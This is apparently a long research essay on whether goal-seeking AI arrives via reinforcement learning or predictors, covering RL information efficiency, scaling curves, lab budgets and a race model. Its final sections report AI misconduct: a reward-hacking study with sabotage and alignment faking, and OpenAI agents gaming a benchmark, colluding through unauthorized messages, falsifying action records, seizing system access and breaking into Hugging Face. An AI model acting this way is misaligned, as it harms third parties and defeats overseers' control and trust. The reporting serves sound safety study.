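The average information in a pass-or-fail result is greatest, at 1 bit, when success and failure are equally likely. For a problem the model solves one time in a hundred, it is only about 0.08 bits, because the model nearly always fails and learns little from each failure.

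Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for an attempt by an early reasoning model. Such an attempt gives at most 1 bit of information, while pretraining on the same number of tokens gives about 30,000 bits for a similar amount of computation. If the model has a 1% chance of success, the ratio rises from 30,000 to about 370,000. Tasks for agents are longer. Ord guesses that o3 needed around a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. At that length, the ratio is about three million even at the success rate where an attempt gives the full 1 bit.

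These ratios compare how much a model could learn, and Ord notes that it may learn less. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt. Some information is also far more useful than the rest. The exact wording of a web comment teaches a model very little that anybody wants, whereas success at the task is what the developer cares about.

A small amount of information can change a model's behaviour greatly if it selects among abilities the model already has. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training, so rewards for correct answers gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or less than a megabyte. Ord's figures for GPT-4 imply about 3 × 10¹³ bits from pretraining, nearly six million times as many. Yet R1-Zero's score on the mathematics competition rose about fivefold.

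Ord suspects that reinforcement learning lacks breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that its developers never had in mind. If he is right, a project that started from scratch would have to acquire general knowledge of the world very inefficiently, at one bit per attempt. This is another reason to doubt that deliberate goal-seeking takes less compute than the accidental kind, unless the project starts from a predictor.

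### How far more reinforcement learning goes

For pretraining, researchers have long been able to predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Khatri and colleagues tried to do the same for reinforcement learning, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and regularly tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of training. Its success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

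*R*(*C*) − *R*₀ = (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

Here *R*(*C*) is the success rate after an amount of compute *C*, *R*₀ is the rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling the curve approaches. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. In one of their fits, *B* was about 2, which means that a model trained with three times *M* has made 90% of its possible gain. A model trained with ten times *M* has made 99%, so more compute adds almost nothing.

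In their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted those from the next 50,000. They also used it to compare training methods and found that these had different performance ceilings. Computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised one method's ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones.

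Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens per attempt, instead of about 14,000, slowed its early progress but raised its performance ceiling. Starting from a larger model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, a much bigger model from Meta, did better than the small one after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Compute used to train a predictor therefore reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning, so a project that tried to build goal-seeking AI directly, without starting from a large predictor, would be at a disadvantage.

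Two of their other improvements deal directly with the shortage of information, and both raised the ceiling. They dropped any problem on which the model's attempts had all succeeded or all failed, and they stopped returning to problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time.

Most of these experiments used mathematics, with a little code, and the test problems resembled the training ones. The researchers did not test agents that take many steps in an outside environment, leaving them for later work. Those agents matter most in the debate about which path comes first, and nobody has published a comparable curve for frontier agents of this kind.

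### Ord's case that the cheap gains are nearly over

Ord reached a gloomier conclusion from two charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. One plotted the model's score on a mathematics competition against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plotted it against the compute used to answer each question. Using 100 times as much compute per question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

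The second line is about half as steep, so Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times as much compute to match a hundredfold increase in thinking time. A later chart is fairly consistent with this. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then adds pretraining to the comparison. Earlier studies suggested that 100 times as much pretraining improves a model about as much as 1,000 times as much thinking time. Reinforcement learning has to grow by the square of the equivalent increase in thinking time, so a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much of it. Companies could manage increases on that scale while they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% to 10% of the computing power used for pretraining, the total for training rises by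 only about 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. In November 2025 Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning before reinforcement learning could no longer grow while adding so little to the total.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimates his slopes from very few data points, and that better methods can change them. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best method improved more than twice as steeply as the kind DeepSeek had used, though the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the total cost, so its early charts may be a poor guide to what careful developers can achieve. Epoch recommends taking the factor of 10,000 "with a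 grain of salt".

In the forum discussion *How well does RL scale*, one reader also objected that thinking time eventually stops helping, and that reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. He asked whether a version of Grok 4 with only pretraining could match the finished one if it thought for 100 times as long. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets models make use of longer reasoning, and said most of its benefit came from this. But users then have to pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model.

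Another reader found a gap between Ord's two arguments. If reinforcement learning always takes 10,000 times as much compute per bit, its curve on a logarithmic chart shifts sideways but stays just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if the compute needed kept growing. Compute per attempt does grow, because attempts get longer as training goes on. If their length rises in proportion to the number of attempts so far, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many attempts. That could explain why the curve was half as steep, but not a millionfold penalty. The reader guessed that matching 100 times as much pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

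I would put little weight on these multipliers, since they are based on a few charts about one kind of mathematics problem.

The effect of thinking time has better support, because Ord finds similar gains for models from two companies and on more than one benchmark. Thinking time is also the kind of adjustable setting that Yudkowsky worried about. A danger threshold measured only in training compute is therefore incomplete, since a model that is harmless at its usual thinking time might be dangerous if somebody let it think for 100 times as long.

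### Horizon length

The idea that long tasks make training expensive is older than reasoning models. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She used the human brain to estimate how large a transformative AI system might need to be, then asked how much compute it would take to train one. Part of her answer was the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model needs, on average, before the developers can tell whether a small change to it was an improvement. In simplified form:

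training compute = compute per second of experience × horizon length in seconds × number of samples

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second of experience and needs 10¹² samples. If each sample lasts one second, training takes 10²⁷ FLOP. If the model has to work for an hour before anyone can score it, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. Predicting text has a very short horizon because the model gets a score for every token, while a model learning to run a company would wait a very long time for each score.

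Cotra considered short horizons of up to about 17 minutes, medium ones of up to about 12 days and long ones of up to about 32 years, and she gave the medium range the most weight. This counts against the direct path coming first. If a system has to practise long projects to pursue long-term goals, deliberate training could take thousands of times more computing power than prediction.

This can now be compared with some evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks and gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour and GPT-5 at about three and a half hours. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The horizon had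 doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

Most of the tasks behind these measurements involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is often not reliable enough to use. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The latest results therefore can't show whether growth has slowed.

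On a simple reading of Cotra's formula, training compute should rise in proportion to the horizon. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's horizon grew 17-fold, while Epoch AI's estimate of training compute grew only 1.6-fold, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Better algorithms would have to account for the remaining factor of 11 in just under two years. That is possible, but the faster growth since 2024, with the horizon doubling every 89 days, or growing about 17-fold each year, makes it harder to believe. A commenter on Ord's post put the growth of training compute at about 12-fold every two years, or 3.5-fold per year, so algorithms would have to become about five times as efficient every year to make up the difference.

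A likelier explanation is that the two horizons measure different things. METR's horizon is the length of the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's is how long a model has to wait for feedback during training. Developers trained their models mostly at a horizon of one token, then did a smaller amount of training on longer attempts, and the models could then complete tasks that take people hours. Cotra came to find short-horizon training more plausible, which was one of her reasons in 2022 for moving her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040.

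Her multiplier still applies within reinforcement learning. Ord guesses that a model uses a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. If token use grows in proportion to task length, one attempt at a month of human work, about 167 hours, would take about 110 million tokens. Making as many attempts as R1-Zero did would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ tokens, roughly 60 times Ord's figure for GPT-4's entire pretraining. Developers can avoid generating that many tokens only if training on shorter tasks keeps carrying over to longer ones, or if people find ways to score a long project before it ends.

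### What anyone knows about the danger thresholds

Nobody has measured the threshold of computing power at which a system becomes dangerous on any path. For the indirect path, the largest known predictors took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, but their developers trained them further before release, and few people outside the companies have used such models without that extra training. If Cohen and Hutter are right, there may be no such threshold.

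Even less is known about how much compute learning from scratch would need. Training OpenAI Five took about 1/7,500 as much compute as training Grok 4, and it could play only one video game. A project with as much compute as Grok 4 would also need an environment rich enough to teach a model about the world, and nobody has built one.

The combined path has had by far the most use. People have used Grok 4 since 2025 without a catastrophe, but that doesn't prove the path's threshold lies above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A system might already be past the threshold and do no great harm because its goals are acceptable, or because nobody has given it the access it would need.

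Orthonormal's argument depends more on the gap between the thresholds than on where either one lies. Researchers could estimate this gap by testing predictors of several sizes for dangerous abilities before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools and thinking time. If a small model could do after reinforcement learning what only a much larger model could do without it, the difference in their compute would show how much of a lead reinforcement learning gives. DeepSeek's results for R1-Zero make this comparison at a single size, but they measure skill at school mathematics rather than dangerous abilities.

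## Money for each path, and a simple model of the race

A direct project might need less compute than a predictor to become dangerous and still get there later, because it may have less money to spend on compute. orthonormal didn't expect money to be the obstacle. He forecast that "OpenAI-sized amounts of money" would go to goal-oriented language projects. We can now check this against company accounts and funding announcements, and use them to estimate how much less money a separate direct project would have than the largest laboratories.

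### What training costs

In 2020 Lambda, a company that rents out computing hardware, estimated that training GPT-3 would cost about $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, about 107 times the figure for GPT-3. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, so each calculation cost roughly one-fifteenth as much. This comparison is rough because the two estimates use different methods.

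Adding reinforcement learning to a finished predictor can cost far less than training the predictor. Guo and colleagues estimate that turning DeepSeek's base model into R1 cost $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 per hour. On the same assumption, the base model cost about $5.6 million, so the conversion added about 5%. Both figures leave out salaries and earlier experiments.

The second stage has since become much more expensive. If xAI split Grok 4's compute equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, as its launch chart suggests, the reinforcement learning cost about $245 million, more than 800 times as much as R1's.

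Developers also have to pay for tasks the model can practise on. They buy many of these from outside companies as RL environments. An environment might be a working copy of an online shop, with a list of purchases for the model to make and a program that checks whether it made them. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic may not have spent that much, but even the plan shows how far spending on the combined path had grown beyond R1's budget.

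### What a leading laboratory spends

A laboratory's total budget is much larger than the cost of one training run. The best public accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a company must publish before selling shares to the public in the United States. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

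*Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That is almost five times the $1.20 billion spent in the first half of 2025, a year earlier. Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it allocates them, so outsiders can't tell how much money went to prediction and how much to reinforcement learning.

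Customers now cover a large part of the cost. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.3 billion, about 14 times that of a year earlier. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Gwern argued on economic grounds that customers want outcomes more than information, and customers of this kind are now helping to pay for the next base model.

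Investors have supplied even more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) counts $141 billion raised by Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Tom's Hardware reaches about the same total. Once suppliers deliver the capacity, the five largest deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026, so these plans depend on continued growth.

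### Companies that start from other designs

Two companies raised about a billion dollars each in spring 2026 to build goal-directed AI without a language model at its centre. One is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving DeepMind. Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed Venture Partners led its $1.1 billion seed round, which valued the company at $5.1 billion including the new money, according to *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, its law firm.

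*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of Ineffable's investors, describes a system that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, with "No pre-training. No imitation." Investors have a reason to make a design sound distinctive, but this fits what Silver says. City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup* quotes him comparing human data to a fossil fuel that "has provided an amazing shortcut". He plans to train agents in simulated environments instead. He knows the alternative well, since he also helped build Google's Gemini language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*.

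Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that three of Silver's former colleagues on AlphaStar have joined him. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, will run reinforcement learning. All three know from AlphaStar how hard it is for an agent to learn from scratch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable will rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors from Google's cloud business.

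Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI is building the world models that LeCun's 2022 design calls for.

IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reports that AMI had about a dozen researchers at its launch and hoped to have 50 within six months. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that it "starts with fundamental research" and can't release a product within three months, as an ordinary AI startup might, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Observer's *Yann LeCun’s Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026) reports that the company expects its technology to be used first in places such as factories and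 hospitals. Ineffable is a purer example of the direct path, because AMI has to train a good predictor before its planner is useful.

Journalists call such companies "neolabs". The Economist counted 29 that had started within two years and raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. The richest may be Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which has reportedly raised $8 billion. Not all of the $23 billion is for new designs. For example, Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, offers a service for finetuning existing models.

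Investors have also funded projects that aim to automate research. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop in August 2026 and raised $1.2 billion. Its agents propose experiments, run them and use the results to plan more, starting with machine learning. Inc. Russia reports Dean's claim that the agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles of improving models and infrastructure, but adds that there is no evidence they can develop stronger AI models entirely by themselves.

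These are very large sums for new companies, but Anthropic would spend most of them quickly. In the first half of 2026, its training, research and internal use cost at least $33 million a day in compute. At that rate, each sum would last about this long:

| Recipient | Amount raised | Time it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | 31 days |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 34 days |
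| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 37 days |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | 2 months |
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | 8 months |
| All 29 neolabs in The Economist's count | $23 billion | 23 months |

Some investors have backed several designs at once. Google has invested in Anthropic and Ineffable and sells computing power to both, while Nvidia has invested in Ineffable, AMI and Safe Superintelligence. These investors don't need to know which design will work, so it is more likely that someone will always be able to fund a direct project.

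### Where the OpenAI-sized money went

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, so $1 billion is a reasonable reading of "OpenAI-sized" at the time of orthonormal's argument. By 2026, Anthropic alone was spending about that much every month on training, research and internal use. It trains its language models both to predict text and to complete tasks, and sells them largely to complete tasks. If such a company counts as a goal-oriented language project, the forecast was correct but the amount was far too low.

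The forecast is less accurate if it referred to projects separate from those that build predictors. Ineffable and AMI each raised almost exactly what Microsoft put into OpenAI in 2019, but neither is building a language model. Most of the money for goal-oriented language work went to companies that were already training the largest predictors. These companies don't publish the share they spend on making models pursue goals, so outsiders can't tell whether that spending grew as fast as their total budgets.

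### A simple model of the race

A small calculation shows how money and danger thresholds combine. Suppose that a path crosses its threshold as soon as its largest project can afford enough effective compute, and that this compute grows at a steady rate. Then

years to threshold = log₁₀(threshold / present effective compute) / *g*

where *g* is the yearly growth in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a path that must grow 1,000-fold and grows tenfold each year will take three years.

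The three cases below use invented numbers:

| Case | Path | Growth still needed | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indirect | 10,000-fold | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | Direct | 100,000-fold | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Indirect | 10,000-fold | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 2 | Direct | 100,000-fold | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | Indirect | 10,000-fold | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | Direct, starting from the predictor | 100-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 |

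In case 1, the direct path's threshold is 100 times lower than the indirect path's, which is the advantage orthonormal expected. But its budget is 1,000 times smaller, and the calculation assumes that a dollar buys the same effective compute on either path. The indirect path needs four orders of magnitude. For the direct path, the lower threshold subtracts two and the smaller budget adds three, so it needs five and loses by ten months.

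When both paths grow at the same rate, that rate affects how long the race takes but not which path wins. If growth were half as fast, both times would double and the predictor would still come first. The direct path wins only if its advantage in threshold is larger than its disadvantage in budget.

The real difference in funding is probably smaller than the thousandfold difference in case 1. If Ineffable put all its money into compute over three years, it would spend about $370 million a year. Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost about $12 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, which is about 32 times as much, or 1.5 orders of magnitude. With a threshold 100 times lower, a direct project on Ineffable's budget would need 3.5 orders of magnitude and would win by about five months.

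But learning from scratch may well take more compute than accidental goal-seeking, because each attempt provides so little information. If its threshold were ten times higher instead of 100 times lower, the same project would need 6.5 orders of magnitude and take 5.4 years, about two years longer than the predictor. Anthropic's money isn't really a budget for pure prediction either, so this comparison only gives an idea of the scale.

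Case 2 keeps everything from case 1 except that the direct path's budget also grows tenfold each year relative to the predictor's. This adds one order of magnitude to the direct path's yearly growth, and it wins by about a year. In this example, the two paths would tie if the direct path's relative budget only doubled each year, so it could win with much less than tenfold growth.

Such a shift can't continue for long. At the start of case 2, the direct project has 0.1% of the predictor's budget, and by the time it crosses its threshold it has about 19%. Less than a year later it would have the larger budget. Funding for new companies also tends to arrive in jumps. Ineffable became a company in November 2025 and had its $1.1 billion by the following April. A single tenfold jump in the direct project's budget would produce a tie in case 1.

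### When the direct project starts from the predictor

In the first two cases, each path has to pay for all its own compute. In case 3, the direct project starts with the largest predictor and trains it to pursue goals, so it benefits from the compute already spent on prediction and no longer has a smaller budget. If the converted system's threshold is still 100 times lower than the pure predictor's, including the compute for conversion, it needs only two more orders of magnitude of compute and reaches its threshold in half the time the predictor takes.

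The two paths are then no longer independent. If a company doubles its spending on prediction, both dates move about three months closer, because both depend on the same model. Taking money away from prediction would delay both dates. The budgets drop out of the comparison, and the time between the two dates is

lead of the converted system = log₁₀(*P* / *D*) / *g*

where *P* is the pure predictor's threshold and *D* is the converted system's, as in the earlier inequality *D* ≤ *P* + *c*. With a threshold 100 times lower, the lead is 20 months. With one only half as high, it is three months.

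The inequality also limits how far behind the converted system can be. In the worst case for the direct path, conversion adds no dangerous ability that the predictor would not have anyway, so the project has to wait for the predictor to reach its own threshold and then pay the extra cost *c*. The delay is at most

log₁₀(1 + *c* / *P*) / *g*

If conversion costs 5% as much as the predictor, as it did for R1, this comes to about six days. If it costs as much as the predictor, which may have been true of Grok 4, it comes to three months. People also need time to do the work, but sometimes not much. DeepSeek released its base model in December 2024 and R1 the following month.

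In case 3, the direct path therefore either wins, possibly by a lot, or loses by a few months at most. This supports orthonormal's conclusion much better than the first two cases do, although the outcome now depends on what one company does with its largest model rather than on a race between two kinds of project. If the only company with a big enough predictor refused to convert it and kept others from using it, the race would again resemble case 1.

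### What decides the result and what anyone can measure

The model needs estimates of growth, budgets and thresholds, and growth is the easiest to check against evidence. The invented rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year is about 16-fold annual growth in effective compute. By the estimate in the discussion of Ord's work, training compute has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for pretraining by a factor of about three each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective compute grows about tenfold, or one order of magnitude, a year. At that rate, the times in case 1 become four and five years.

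It is less certain that anyone can pay for such growth until the end of the race. Training compute that keeps growing 3.5-fold a year for 3.3 years will increase about 65-fold. If chips become five times cheaper per calculation in that time, a laboratory that now spends $12 billion a year would have to spend about $150 billion. That is more than the $103 billion a year for Anthropic's five largest compute deals, which also have to cover the chips that serve customers. If spending slowed for everyone, both paths would take longer, but the slowdown would tend to favor a direct project that was still small, because such a project could keep growing quickly for a while at little cost.

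Budgets are fairly easy to measure when companies publish accounts or announce funding. Companies don't publish how they split spending between prediction and reinforcement learning, but the split matters mostly in cases 1 and 2, where the paths compete with separate budgets. Estimating how much effective compute a budget buys is harder for a design such as Ineffable's, because researchers have years of results on how efficiently language models learn but nothing comparable for an agent that is supposed to learn everything from experience.

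The thresholds matter most, and nobody has measured them. If all the other numbers in case 1 were exactly right but the direct path's threshold advantage could be anywhere from 10 to 10,000, the direct project would take between 2.5 and 5 years, compared with 3.3 for the predictor. We therefore couldn't predict the winner even if we knew everyone's budget exactly. Testing predictors before and after reinforcement learning could give the ratio *P* / *D*, but nobody can run a similar test yet on an agent that learns everything from scratch, because no such agent has reached broad competence at any size.

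The formula also treats compute as the only thing a project lacks. LeBrun's warning about fundamental research suggests that AMI still needs ideas as well as chips, and the same is probably true of Ineffable. If so, either company could get ten times the money and be no closer to its threshold until somebody came up with the missing ideas.

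## Which path led to the goal-seeking seen in AI systems by 2026

Although the danger thresholds are unknown, we can still ask where the goal-seeking that AI systems have already shown came from. Developers may have trained it in by rewarding results, a user or scaffold may have prompted it by giving the model a goal in words, or it may have appeared without anyone intending it. One system can combine all three.

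### From GPT-3 to the agents of 2026

| Date | System | Source of its goal-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | GPT-3 connected to a command line | Prompted. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text. |
| 2023 | AutoGPT, a scaffold around a chat model | Prompted. The user typed in a goal, and the system tended to get stuck. |
| September 2024 | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | Trained in, through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. |
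| January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1-Zero | Trained in. DeepSeek rewarded a base model for correct answers. |
| 2025 | Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex | Trained in and prompted. OpenAI rewarded success at coding tasks, and users chose the task. |
| May 2026 | OpenAI agents still in training | Trained in, with unintended methods. Agents that lacked a file they needed left messages asking other agents for it. |
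| July 2026 | OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face | Trained in and prompted, but what they ended up pursuing was unintended. |

These dates suggest that orthonormal was right. The early systems had goals only because people typed them in, and they pursued those goals badly. By the time AI systems could stay on a task for hours, developers were training them with rewards for results. No model in the table developed a lasting goal by itself from training on prediction alone.

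The dates can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of scale, though, because the later systems also started from much better predictors. A 2026 base model in a good scaffold might also stay on task well. Researchers have to vary the stages of training to find out what each one contributes.

### Goals that outlast the training that produced them

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used networks small enough to train more than a hundred times. Each network controlled an agent in a maze and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal object, and others on two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, including shapes and colours it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

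Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two such objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of *A* − score of *B*))

If object *A* scores one point higher than the other object, an agent should choose *A* about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs were 89.73% accurate in predicting which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. The agents had therefore learned something like a consistent ranking that extended well beyond their training, and they had learned it from reward alone, with no text to imitate.

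Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some of their attraction to the first, even when the second stage didn't reward it. If the two goal objects shared a feature, such as shape, the second stage strengthened the attraction to that feature, and the agent learned less about what was new. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences a lot. Brown and Young could predict an agent's preferences fairly well from its training history, using a model with only a few parameters.

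If large language models are similar, what a developer rewarded last may be a poor guide to what a model will pursue. But these networks were trained only by reinforcement learning, and only to cross an 8-by-8 maze. The experiment shows that the direct path can produce goals nobody chose, but it doesn't show what a model acquires in pretraining.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic continued pretraining a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks from Anthropic's own training in which those cheats worked. One cheat made a program exit early so that it appeared to have passed its tests.

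The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also started doing things that had earned it no reward. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked it about its goals, its private reasoning showed it pretending to be aligned about half the time.

When the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated nearly every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The rewards were the same with both prompts, so reward alone can't explain the difference. The researchers think that the model had learned in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so rewarding it for cheating made it behave more like someone who cheats, unless the prompt presented cheating as acceptable. If they are right, reinforcement learning set off the misbehaviour, and what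 the model had learned from text determined how far it spread beyond cheating.

The researchers had deliberately given the model the documents about cheating and chosen tasks where cheating worked. A less artificial case came in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI trained its agents to do

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

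According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, among other things.

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of the reinforcement learning that had produced this model and found that the training had rewarded some troubling methods. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to put a particular time on a social media post but had no tool for setting the time. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

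This kind of probing became more common over one of the research model's training runs, and OpenAI found that cheating rose too. Agents also occasionally used shared infrastructure to exchange messages without permission. The overall rate of these messages stayed fairly constant, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data that the agents were supposed to keep separate, rose sharply. OpenAI normally gives its models a tool for working together, and it believes the unauthorized messages began as an extension of what the models learned from using it.

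OpenAI wanted models that would keep working until they got results, so in the terms of this debate it was building outer optimisers. It did not want them to use these methods, but training rewarded any result that looked right, however the model got it.

### What the agents pursued instead of their tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws. In each task, the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a program with a known flaw. The agents were told to use only that flaw and warned that they would fail if they got the flag another way. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

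The benchmark's creators put the share of impossible tasks at 30–40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents were more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Within hours of starting, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks.

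The agents could have submitted those flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flags. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. No such check existed, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool it. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones. Others tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, and all of the alterations were small tests.

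The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, looking for something on the company's systems that would help them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were trying to get answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI also says they tried to cheat by finding solutions online. But METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

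METR's evidence includes the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. An AI system labeled each agent's reasons for joining, with more than one allowed. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. When METR had it pick one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

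The numbers therefore fit METR's account better but don't rule out the other. The two accounts differ fairly little on where the goal came from, since in both the agents wanted a passing score and had given up on the skill the test was meant to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent that cared about the assigned task would have reported that it was impossible.

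### Helping the group

Some agents went further and gave up their own chance of passing by running experiments likely to crash their programs or make them fail, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Coordinating agents sometimes pressured others to volunteer. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated before deciding: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

This is hard to explain if each agent was only pursuing the highest score for itself. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents' training in teamwork might account for it, although METR did not investigate this. If so, OpenAI had rewarded a habit in small, supervised teams, and the agents carried it over to a large group of unfamiliar agents with different tasks. That would fit Brown and Young's finding that attractions learned in one setting extend to others.

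METR found that the agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One refused to join in because it considered the attack malicious. Another persuaded a fellow agent not to email a real researcher under false pretences. But over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board still joined the attack. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

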